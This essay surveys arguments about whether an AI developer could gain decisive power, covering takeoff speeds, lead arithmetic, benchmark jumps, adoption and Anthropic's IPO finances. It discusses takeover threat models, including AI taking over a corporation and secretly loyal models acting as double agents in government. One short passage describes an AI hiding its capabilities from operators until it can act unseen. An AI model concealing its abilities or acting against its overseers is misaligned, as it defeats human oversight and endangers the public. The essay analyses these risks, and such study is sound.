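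Christiano doubted that a project that hoarded its technology could keep up with its competitors. Companies sell their technology because the income pays for more research, so a project that refuses to sell has less money than its competitors. Investors could not make up the difference for long if AI made the economy grow very fast. If everyone else's wealth doubled each year, a fund that did not grow would shrink to an eighth of its former size relative to theirs in three years. A developer can avoid part of this problem by selling the use of a technology without revealing how it works. Google does this with its search engine, and AI companies do it when they sell access to their models but keep the weights.

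### The premise Kokotajlo withdrew

In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo still holds that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a gradual takeoff and that leads of this length are reasonably common. But he withdraws his argument that a project would have a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for several years, because he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. As far as he could tell, none of his critics had caught this mistake.

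Suppose the leading project has 90 ideas its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If research then becomes ten times as fast for everyone, the rival gains 300 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. The lead needed for domination also shrinks, from 30 years to three, so the leader has a tenth of the necessary lead both before and after the acceleration.

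Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If the first car enters the ramp three seconds before the second, it is still three seconds ahead at full speed, although the distance between them has grown. But if a strong wind behind both cars supplies 90 per cent of the acceleration, as public discoveries might supply 90 per cent of the leading project's new ideas, the first car gains a little distance while its lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

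Under the correction, domination by one company becomes less likely as research is spread more widely, but it remains possible. Kokotajlo still thinks that a corporation would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, but he was sceptical about companies. Kokotajlo answers that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He imagines a corporation using advanced technology to capture the US government through lobbying and activism, usually after AI systems have taken over the corporation itself. He has since focused more on the point of no return than on decisive advantages.

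### Cotra's argument about defence

In her 2026 essay "Could a company overpower nations", on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need it because AI systems can now find flaws faster than people could fix them unaided. If AI makes fraud subtler and far more frequent, auditors may need AI to keep up. If AI can write propaganda that persuades almost anyone of anything, people may need AI to filter what reaches them. Eventually every army might depend on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run armies.

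This dependence would matter less if many suppliers sold equally good protection. Cotra thinks the leading companies are close to that now, but that research automation could change this. Once AI greatly accelerates AI research, a company a few months ahead could quickly build systems far more powerful than its competitors'. Neither human institutions nor other companies' AI could then defend against that company. People might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

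Cotra sees two ways the leading company could use its position. It could supply the police and the armed forces with AI that is secretly loyal to the company or its chief executive, so that double agents would in effect run the government. Or it could withhold its best system from sale and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. She calls the weapons scenario plausible, depending on the speed of the takeoff. Her proposed remedies concern outside access to companies' internal models and whom those models obey.

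Dependence on AI also gives a supplier a kind of power that Kokotajlo's military comparisons leave out, because the supplier can use it without attacking anyone. A company that provides the only adequate defence against a new threat can threaten to withdraw the service, so customers cannot safely refuse a higher price or new conditions. This power disappears once a second company offers protection of similar quality, so it depends heavily on the size of the lead.

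### How a few months become a large gap

Cotra gives no figures, but the arithmetic is simple. If capability doubles every D months and a rival is L months behind, the leader's capability exceeds the rival's by

gap = 2^(L/D)

Suppose that capability doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates for METR's time horizon. A four-month lead then makes the leader's model twice as capable as its rival's. If progress runs four times as fast, capability doubles every month, and the same lead makes the leader's model 2^4, or 16, times as capable. When the leader's model can handle 16-hour tasks, the rival's would be limited to one-hour tasks, compared with eight-hour tasks at the slower pace.

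The capability gap takes time to widen. Suppose the leader's AI starts to quadruple the speed of the leader's research, while the rival continues at the old pace until its own AI reaches the same level four months later. In those months the leader's capability doubles four times and the rival's doubles once, so the leader goes from 2 times as capable as the rival to 16 times. The rival then speeds up as well, and the ratio stays at 16.

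If research instead speeds up for both companies at the same time, perhaps because both rely on the same published methods or can buy the same AI tools, the gap stays at 2 and the rival's delay falls from four months to one. Kokotajlo had overlooked this effect in 2019.

| Case | Leader's advantage | Rival's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company speeds up | 2 times | 4 months |
| The leader speeds up fourfold and the rival does so four months later | 16 times | 4 months |
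| Both work at the faster pace, but leaks cut the rival's delay to two months | 4 times | 2 months |
| Both speed up fourfold at the same moment | 2 times | 1 month |

Cotra's conclusion therefore holds only if most of the acceleration comes from AI that each company builds and keeps to itself. Companies that train their own models and use them on their own code come closer to meeting this condition than the projects in Kokotajlo's example, which took nine-tenths of their ideas from the public. But these companies still share published research and suppliers, and employees move between them, so the real case is somewhere between the second row of the table and the last.

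In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considered whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth, without aggression. In an August 2025 discussion of the paper, he and Kokotajlo disagreed about how easily followers could copy a leader. Kokotajlo argued that leaks would nearly stop during an intelligence explosion, because no human employee would know the important secrets any longer and a rival cannot place a human spy among AI systems in a data centre. He added that engineers without comparable AI would take about as long as they do now to dissect and copy a new product, which would be out of date by then.

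Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as invention, since AI can do both and a copier starts with extra clues. Kokotajlo agreed that this might nearly hold if the follower had AI of similar strength, but he had in mind a follower with weaker AI. Davidson then estimated that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might correspond to a factor of about a million in effective compute, and he granted that copying could be too slow to close such a gap. A millionfold gap over six months means a doubling about every nine days, much faster than the one-month doubling in the table. He still expected followers to catch up in software once the explosion ended, possibly with years of industrial growth still to come. Kokotajlo expected new factories and robots to spread so quickly that followers could no longer catch up with the leader by then.

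The sum also equates capability with power. Pimpale points out in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that a new weapon may require physical experiments, large amounts of energy, and time to fit into existing forces, and that it may fail when first used. Even a devastating attack may leave the victim able to strike back, for instance with a few surviving nuclear weapons. Countries that expect to lose their ability to retaliate also have a reason to attack the leader's data centres before that happens.

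The closest precedent is the American lead in nuclear weapons from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s. The United States had atomic bombs and the means to deliver them, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would soon catch up. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war, but the idea went no further than a strategy exercise, and Eisenhower recoiled from the expected death toll. Pimpale therefore counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder could plausibly be willing to use it. A company might be more or less willing than a democracy to use a decisive advantage in secret, and we can't tell which from one historical case.

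Other companies can also refuse to cooperate. Davidson's example is ASML, a Dutch company with a strong monopoly on machines for making advanced chips. It could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and work with the second-placed developer. Kokotajlo thinks a developer with superintelligent AI could get around this by stealing ASML's data, buying the company or hiring away its suppliers and staff. He is assuming a system that nobody has built yet, so a developer that is a few months ahead today still has to negotiate.

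### Which of these claims concern the present

Most of the argument for outsized power depends on a later research feedback loop. Cotra claims that present AI systems can find a huge range of flaws in important software, that developers need AI to repair them in time, and that the leading companies have stayed within a few months of each other. She calls ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. If she is right, the gap between leaders today is closer to a factor of 2 than to 16, and a customer who distrusts one company's model can usually switch to another's. Her scenario in which police and armies depend entirely on one company is a forecast.

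Kokotajlo's argument also treats a lead of a few months as decisive only once progress is at least ten times as fast as in the industrial era. Sotala's argument doesn't require any acceleration, because a small lead can be dangerous at today's pace in a field where attackers have the advantage. He didn't claim that any system of 2016 or 2018 had reached that level, so his argument is a reason to examine current models field by field, and cybersecurity is the obvious place to start.

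*The coup that arrived early*, a 2026 essay, claims that one part of the forecast has already come true. Forethought warned in 2025 that chief executives or officials could demand exclusive access to the most advanced AI capabilities. Anthropic gives only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The essay regards this as such exclusive access, though it calls Anthropic's decisions defensible. The comparison holds only in part, because the partners can also use the model, to repair their own software. But Anthropic chooses the partners, and everyone else has to defend their systems with other tools.

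## The view that decisive power comes only with a leap

Anthropic's control over who may use Claude Mythos Preview can also look like ordinary corporate power. A drug company with a patent decides who may buy a medicine that nobody else can make, but few people think this brings it close to decisive power. Customers can wait for a rival's product, and a government can set the price or ban the sale. People who hold this view accept that AI developers are rich and influential. But they think decisive power will come from a far more capable system that arrives late and quickly, and that owning today's models doesn't give anyone even a small share of that power.

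Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this view in a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He expected world output to keep growing by about 5 per cent a year until an AI system suddenly killed everyone. He thought the developer would not hold decisive power even then, because nobody would know how to control the system. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a more hopeful version, in which whoever has the first such AI controls what happens next.

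### A threshold in AI research

Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that this kind of feedback has a threshold, as a nuclear chain reaction does. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split further atoms. Let k be the average number of further atoms that each one splits. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and the first split leads to a total of

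1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

At k = 0.999 the total is 1,000. At k = 1.001, only 0.2 per cent higher, the reaction keeps growing until something else stops it.

In AI research, k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement lets an AI find without human help. A developer has a useful research tool while k is below the threshold, but once k passes it, the improvements sustain themselves and the developer's lead could become overwhelming before any rival reached the same point.

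The formula also supports Christiano's view. Each improvement that people make would lead to a total of 2 improvements at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99, so research would speed up greatly before it became self-sustaining. The disagreement is about how long AI would spend near that threshold. Christiano imagines AI that doubles the speed of the whole field's research, then doubles it again after perhaps six months and again three months later. Yudkowsky thinks AI might go from being mediocre at improving itself to being great at it in only a month, or even an hour. He points out that people took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time on the scale of evolution.

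*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* objects that AI research has no equivalent of the neutrons lost in a nuclear chain reaction. An AI that can keep finding improvements will eventually become far more capable, even if it starts slowly. Yudkowsky's argument also requires a large gap between AI that helps a little and AI that can do everything, but interns in some laboratories are in between, doing much of the work but still needing a professor for the hardest problems. These objections make a sharp threshold less likely but don't rule one out, because a small, smooth change can have an abrupt effect, as it does in the chain reaction.

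### Slow institutions and overlooked prototypes

Yudkowsky also argues that strong but not overwhelming AI might change little, because rules and slow institutions hold back most of the economy. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but may then wait years for permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save less than a day. He makes the same point about houses, aeroplanes and medical technology. He thinks a company could have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when its AI ended the world.

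The best reason to regard developers' present power as ordinary is that a licensing office may be able to overrule them by holding up a model's most valuable uses for years. Christiano answers that there is plenty of room to improve factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips, and that the whole world is unlikely to refuse those improvements. The argument is also weaker in fields where nobody needs a licence. Yudkowsky himself counts coding tools as relatively unregulated, and criminals can use AI to break into a bank's computers without anyone's approval.

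Some abilities might also stay hidden. An AI that could conceal only 95 per cent of what it was doing would have good reason to wait until it could conceal everything before acting. Its operators would then see little change until it was too late.

Yudkowsky also suggests that the decisive system could be an odd prototype that most of the industry had overlooked. His example is AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that a team of about 15 people built at DeepMind while other companies were investing billions in other software. He adds that a year before Bitcoin, there was no currency with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano replies that AlphaGo leapt ahead because a large laboratory entered a field of individual programmers, and that such leaps become much harder once competitors have invested trillions. AI attracts far more money now than it did in 2021, so an overlooked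 route is less likely.

### How output can stay nearly flat

A separate economic argument does not depend on a threshold. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part grows quickly from a tiny base, total output barely changes until AI is about to overtake people. AI could then improve gradually in the laboratory while the economy still fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which requires output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year.

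A commenter replies by working out when this would happen. The commenter is almost certainly Christiano, because he treats the test from Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) as his own and recalls giving a fast takeoff a 30 per cent chance, close to Christiano's known estimate.

The reply assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is AI output plus human output. In the table, AI output triples every year, human output stays at 1, and the two are equal in year 0.

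| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output first doubles within a single year between year 0 and year 1. Over the four years before that, it rises from about 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling. If human output also grows by 3 per cent a year, total output grows by a factor of about 2.2 over those four years, and the economy passes Christiano's test.

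The dividing line is therefore AI output that roughly triples each year. If AI output multiplies by g each year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output reaches 1/(g − 2) of human output. At g = 4, this happens when AI produces half as much as people, and total output has risen by about 50 per cent in the previous four years. At g = 2.5, it happens when AI produces twice as much as people, and total output has nearly tripled over the same period.

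The intermediate stage Christiano predicted does occur, since output grows by 50 per cent one year and doubles the next. But the stage is brief. Three years before the doubling year begins, output growth is still about 2 per cent and looks normal, although AI has been expanding at a constant rate throughout. People who watch only output would have much less warning than people who watch AI itself.

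In the reply, Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff to between 40 and 50 per cent, with almost all of it in cases close to the dividing line. He gave less than 10 per cent to the far more abrupt kind of scenario. He thought AI output was already more than tripling each year, but expected several things to slow the takeoff: people and AI produce more together than they would separately, new computers take time to build, and investment cannot keep growing so fast. On the other hand, almost all AI systems might work on AI research, while few people do. If developers put half of AI's output back into research, progress could speed up noticeably when AI did the work of millions of people rather than billions.

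Developers can have significant power even while output is nearly flat. In year −4 of the table, AI produces about 1 per cent of world output, or roughly a trillion dollars a year. That much money would give a few companies great influence, though much of that influence would be the ordinary kind that comes with wealth. An AI system could also be very good at something dangerous that adds almost nothing to output, such as breaking into computers.

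### ARC-AGI-3 and sudden gains

The sharpest recent jump in a well-known test came in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. A model gets no instructions and must work out each game's rules and goals by playing. The score compares how many actions the model needs with how many people need. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent and described the model as a "step-function change" in frontier capabilities. Epoch's combined capability index rose at a nearly constant rate over the same period.

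Astra also scored 99.9 per cent, but with a different harness, the software around a model that controls its memory and tools. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this figure with the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 per cent in July, so the best score rose steeply over six months but did not leap from almost nothing to 62.7 in a single release.

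Some of the earlier weakness came from the test conditions. On 29 July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted old moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. TNW adds that Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness Nvidia built. Models available in July could therefore do much more than their standard scores suggested.

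The standard harness is the same for every model, but it favours those that write good notes, because each model chooses what to carry forward. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. Better notes may explain part of the gain from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, although knowing what to write down is itself a useful skill.

An average can rise smoothly even when its components jump like this. Suppose an index averages scores on 20 tasks, and each quarter models go from failing one more task to passing it. The index rises five points a quarter, while each task's score goes from 0 to 100 per cent within a single quarter.

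A task can also change suddenly because it needs many correct steps in a row. Suppose that it needs 50, and that a single mistake ruins the attempt:

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of finishing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 7.7% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |

The mistakes halve steadily, but success at the task goes from almost impossible to more likely than not. The best ARC-AGI-3 scores rose in a similar pattern, though they may have risen for a different reason, because a mistake in these games usually adds extra actions rather than ruining the attempt. ARC Prize did notice an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which frontier models play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game.

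The same kind of jump could give a developer power if it came in a field such as hacking rather than puzzle games. If breaking into a well-defended network takes 50 steps, and the chances of success are those in the table, an attacker with a success rate of 0.5 per cent needs about 200 attempts on average, and the defenders will probably notice. At 53 per cent, the attacker needs about two. A developer whose model crossed that range before anyone else's could enter networks that had been safe a few months earlier, even if the model had barely improved at law, medicine or translation. The developer would keep this advantage only until its rivals made the same progress or the defenders repaired their systems.

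It is therefore more plausible that power can arrive suddenly than that it requires a general leap. Astra's results in other fields do not suggest a general leap. TNW reports that it scored 61 on a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor, and did worse on several tests, including long-context reasoning and scientific programming. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and says that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

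### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Yudkowsky's view is hard to test because it allows almost anything to happen before the leap. Christiano predicted in 2021 that OpenAI's coding model Codex would at first be worth less than $10 million a year and that its value would then double roughly every year. Yudkowsky said he could not be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. He also allowed that the decisive technology might at first bring no great jump on existing tasks but improve much faster on less popular ones. Astra's results fit that description, but they are weak evidence for his view because most other results would have fit it too.

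The view would have better support if one model suddenly became far more capable in many unrelated fields, while competitors with similar methods and computing power could not do a tenth as much. If a developer's research went from modestly faster to self-sustaining within weeks, that would support the threshold argument in particular. Either event would be stronger evidence if output and AI revenue had not grown unusually fast beforehand.

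Yudkowsky accepted in 2021 that 10 per cent growth in world output, clearly caused by AI, would look like the start of what Christiano forecast. In his reply to the economic argument, Christiano considers a slow takeoff very likely if AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI becomes transformative. A long period in which AI doubled the pace of research without setting off runaway improvement would also count against a sharp threshold.

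Even without any of these observations, the claim that decisive power comes only with a leap would fail if a developer used a model well short of that leap to do something large that its rivals could not match and no government could stop.

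## The view that adoption, more than capability, confers power

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky disagree about when AI confers great power, but all three tie that power to what AI systems can do. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, focuses instead on what people and organisations do with the systems. It was written by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor. In their view, a model changes little until people have built products on it, learned to use them and reorganised their work, and they expect this to take decades. If they are right, a developer with the best model also needs people to adopt it before it gives the developer power.

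Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal technologies. They expect AI to matter on that scale, but as a tool that people can keep under control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they told critics that their argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down. They expect gradual effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the argument. Rising time horizons and index scores are therefore weak evidence against it.

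### From invention to diffusion

The argument divides the path from the laboratory to the wider economy into four stages. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages mainly with programming.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Research problems |
| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Making a capable model useful and reliable |
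| Early adoption | Individuals create simple apps with AI | Learning to use the product well |
| Adaptation | Extremely personalised software | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. OpenAI can offer one to hundreds of millions of people within days, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because we can't tell from access alone how much people use a model or for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. But barriers to use can fall quickly, as when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically and the use of thinking models rose dramatically.

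Other barriers are harder to remove with a product update. Narayanan and Kapoor treat highly consequential tasks, such as those in medicine, separately. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for work such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Doctors who let a chatbot make their decisions would risk malpractice suits and breach professional codes, and regulators control medical devices. Organisations can be even slower to change. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

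Even where AI is allowed, it may speed up parts of the work that were not causing delays. Earlier software has already made many office tasks quick, so the remaining delays often come from approvals, negotiations and court dates. In law, both sides can use AI to write longer and better arguments, so a dispute may cost as much as before.

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think that power, rather than intelligence, determines a technology's effects. If an AI designs a better aircraft, air travel doesn't change until a manufacturer builds the aircraft and a regulator certifies it. An AI cannot remove these external limits by improving its own design, so Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely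 if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

This definition of power doesn't consider whether others can gain the same power. If every shipping company adopts the same scheduling AI, each can move more cargo, but none gains an advantage over the others. The claim that adoption decides who comes out ahead comes more from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Ding argues that states rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies than by inventing it. If he is right, a country with second-rate models and excellent adoption could overtake the country that trains the best ones.

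*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The logic is fair, since effects that begin gradually can still become unprecedented. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to such criticism that they claim only that people can shape AI's effects at many points between a new capability and its use. They say they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. That weaker claim about shaping AI's effects is easier to defend, but it leaves open how much a developer could do before anyone reached those points.

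They also have some evidence that AI's social effects are harder to foresee than its technical progress. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* predicted the technical progress with what they call eerie accuracy, but Kokotajlo conceded that its forecasts of social effects were mostly in the wrong direction.

### Adoption and productivity

Surveys from the winter of 2025–26 suggest that AI had changed little at most firms. Deccan Herald's *AI adoption* reported in February 2026 that 80 per cent of firms in a large survey from the National Bureau of Economic Research saw no effect of AI on their productivity or employment. In a Gallup poll from the last quarter of 2025, 38 per cent of employees said their workplace had integrated AI, almost the same share as in the previous quarter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the spread of AI felt "sort of surprisingly slow" given what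 was possible.

Software is a harder test for the adoption view, because programmers adopted AI early and need few permits. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (May 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and combined these records with data on each developer's use of AI. They used a matched event study, which compares people who start using a tool with similar people who have not, before and after the start date. This method can't rule out that people adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project.

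The number of commits, or saved changes to code, rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete a programmer's lines. The cumulative rise reached 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous ones. But MIT Sloan reports that developers worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases. For the latest tools, Quartz (2026) reports 741 per cent more lines of code but only 20 per cent more releases. The researchers also found that the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

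Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human steps in software production, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At so low a value, extra AI effort is a poor replacement for missing human effort. The bottleneck formula from Davidson's model shows how poor. An elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to ρ = −3, whereas Davidson assumed −0.5 for AI research. If AI and human effort have equal weight, output relative to its starting level is

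output = (½ · A^(−3) + ½ · H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where A and H are AI and human effort, each starting at 1. If A rises by 180 per cent to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24 per cent, which is not far from the 30 per cent rise in releases. If A then grows without limit, the total gain is still only 26 per cent. With Davidson's value of −0.5, unlimited AI effort would quadruple output.

Equal weights are a simplification, and producing commercial software differs from researching AI. The ceiling also lasts only while people have to do the remaining work, so output can rise again if AI learns to review code and decide what to build. The study is good evidence that better coding tools did not bring a matching rise in finished software up to 2026, but weaker evidence that they never will.

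An earlier study found a smaller effect on output. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million commits by 170,000 programmers. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised programmers' quarterly output of code by 3.6 per cent. They also found that the American lead over other countries in AI use was modest and shrinking. On Ding's theory, that shrinking lead matters more than which country has the best model, because it suggests that the country that invents a coding tool is not the only one to use it widely for long.

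### Revenue and users

Developers' sales are harder to reconcile with slow adoption. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and amended them in November. US rules require the annual accounts in a prospectus to be audited, while interim figures usually get a lighter review. The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

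| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion |
| April–June 2026 | about $11.6 billion |
| July–September 2026 | about $16.8 billion |

Anthropic's revenue was higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. Growth then slowed from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third, though even 45 per cent a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year. The first-quarter figure comes from Fortune (2026), and the second-quarter figure is the remainder of the $16.29 billion that Anthropic reported for the half-year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the third-quarter figure from Bloomberg.

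Outsiders know less about OpenAI, which has not sold shares to the public. Fortune cites an August 2026 Bloomberg report that put OpenAI's revenue run rate above $40 billion, but warns that OpenAI may calculate the figure differently from Anthropic. A run rate scales revenue from a short recent period up to a full year, so it exceeds a growing company's actual sales over the past year.

ChatGPT's user numbers also grew quickly after an early slowdown. It reached 100 million users about two months after launch. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it had apparently reached only 200 million a year later, which suggested that it was running out of curious early users. But in October 2025, Altman claimed 800 million weekly users. This figure is poor evidence of deep adoption, because someone who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day.

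Anthropic's revenue is better evidence, because most of it comes from customers who pay according to how much they use its models. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, compared with about 950 a year earlier. They included more than half of the Fortune 500. Sacra (2026), an investment research site, reports that these customers paid Anthropic $26.1 billion over those 12 months, 74 per cent of its revenue.

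Even so, spending on AI is a cost to the firms that adopt it and does not prove that they produce more. HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* attributes much of the revenue to computer coding, where Demirer and colleagues found far more code than finished software. Large companies and programmers have adopted AI quickly and heavily, even though most firms in the NBER survey saw no effect on their productivity. Anthropic's revenue over the year to September was about $35 billion, or roughly 0.03 per cent of world output. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the wider economy would change slowly, but a developer can grow very large in the meantime.

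Anthropic also seems to be betting against the view that adoption matters most. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company claims that rivals will beat it if that plan fails. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected developers to shift towards building products and helping customers use them. OpenAI does send engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, so developers appear to be pursuing both strategies.

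### Market power and customers' dependence

A company has market power if it can raise its prices without losing most of its customers to a rival. A telephone monopoly has market power even if its technology is old, but significant power through AI has to come from the AI's capability. High revenue does not show which kind of power a developer has.

In *Are Frontier Models Becoming A Commodity?* (2026), Josh Bersin doubts that developers have much power. Companies can choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, or use free open-weight ones, and Bersin thinks most of the value comes from the applications and data around the models. If models are interchangeable, competition pushes their price towards the cost of running them, and a customer who dislikes one supplier's terms can switch to another.

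Parts of Anthropic's accounts support him. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025 and that many large clients had no long-term contract. Anthropic's five largest customers still supplied about 25 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. Such large customers can bargain over prices, and those who pay by use can cut their spending immediately. Mowshowitz links the slower growth in the third quarter to users' dislike of several Claude models and the appeal of OpenAI's Astra, so some customers seem able to switch providers. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11 per cent in that quarter, which is low for a monopolist, though heavy spending on research can hide a large profit on each sale.

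Narayanan has since described how adoption itself could make customers dependent. In July 2026, he and Kapur argued in *Up the Stack* that developers will probably escape the commodity trap by selling products built on their models as well as the models themselves. They warned that this could lock customers in and reduce competition. A company can replace a model fairly easily if it only sends the model questions, but if it has moved its documents, access rights and daily procedures into one developer's system, it has to rebuild all of these before it can leave.

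Suppose a firm pays $1 million a year for such a system, a rival offers an equally good one at the same price, and switching would cost $2 million. Over five years, the current supplier could charge up to $400,000 a year more before the firm would save money by leaving. As the firm integrates the system more deeply, the supplier gains power even if the supplier's model is no better than the rival's. The consultancy BCG reports that chief executives increasingly ask whether they are committing too much to a single platform. Bersin compares AI models with relational databases, which he says became a commodity. Many companies still found it slow and costly later to leave their database supplier.

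Sacra also reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning that customers from a year earlier, including those who have since left, now spend about nine times as much in total. This shows that customers rely on Claude much more than they did, but not whether they feel trapped or simply like the product. A better test would be whether they stay after a large price rise when a rival offers an equally good model.

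So far, most of this looks like ordinary and limited market power. A developer could raise its prices or favour some customers, as a large software company can, but most customers have another supplier of similar quality. A developer would have more power if, as in Cotra's argument, customers needed a capability that no other developer had. Lock-in makes such an advantage last longer, because customers who have built their work around one system may stay after a rival catches up.

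### Suppliers of chips and cloud services

Developers also depend on their suppliers. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, or about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. An early version of the prospectus set out $518 billion of spending on cloud services, computing and infrastructure in the coming years. Mowshowitz puts the commitments in the October filing at roughly $800 billion, more than 20 times Anthropic's revenue over the past year. If a major supplier delayed its chips or data centres, Anthropic would have trouble serving its customers and training its next model.

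Some of Anthropic's suppliers also own part of it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns nearly 10 per cent and Amazon close to 11 per cent. Both hold non-voting shares, while the founders' company has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Alphabet and Amazon therefore have little say as shareholders, but they can still bargain over the price and supply of computing. Google has a further reason to bargain hard because it sells competing models.

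Investors have given Anthropic the money to keep buying computing. It sold shares on 18 November 2026 at $83 each and received about $79.4 billion, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports plans to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or more than 40 times its revenue over the past year. That price reflects what investors hope Anthropic will become, and if those hopes fell, Anthropic would find it harder to pay for its next round of computing.

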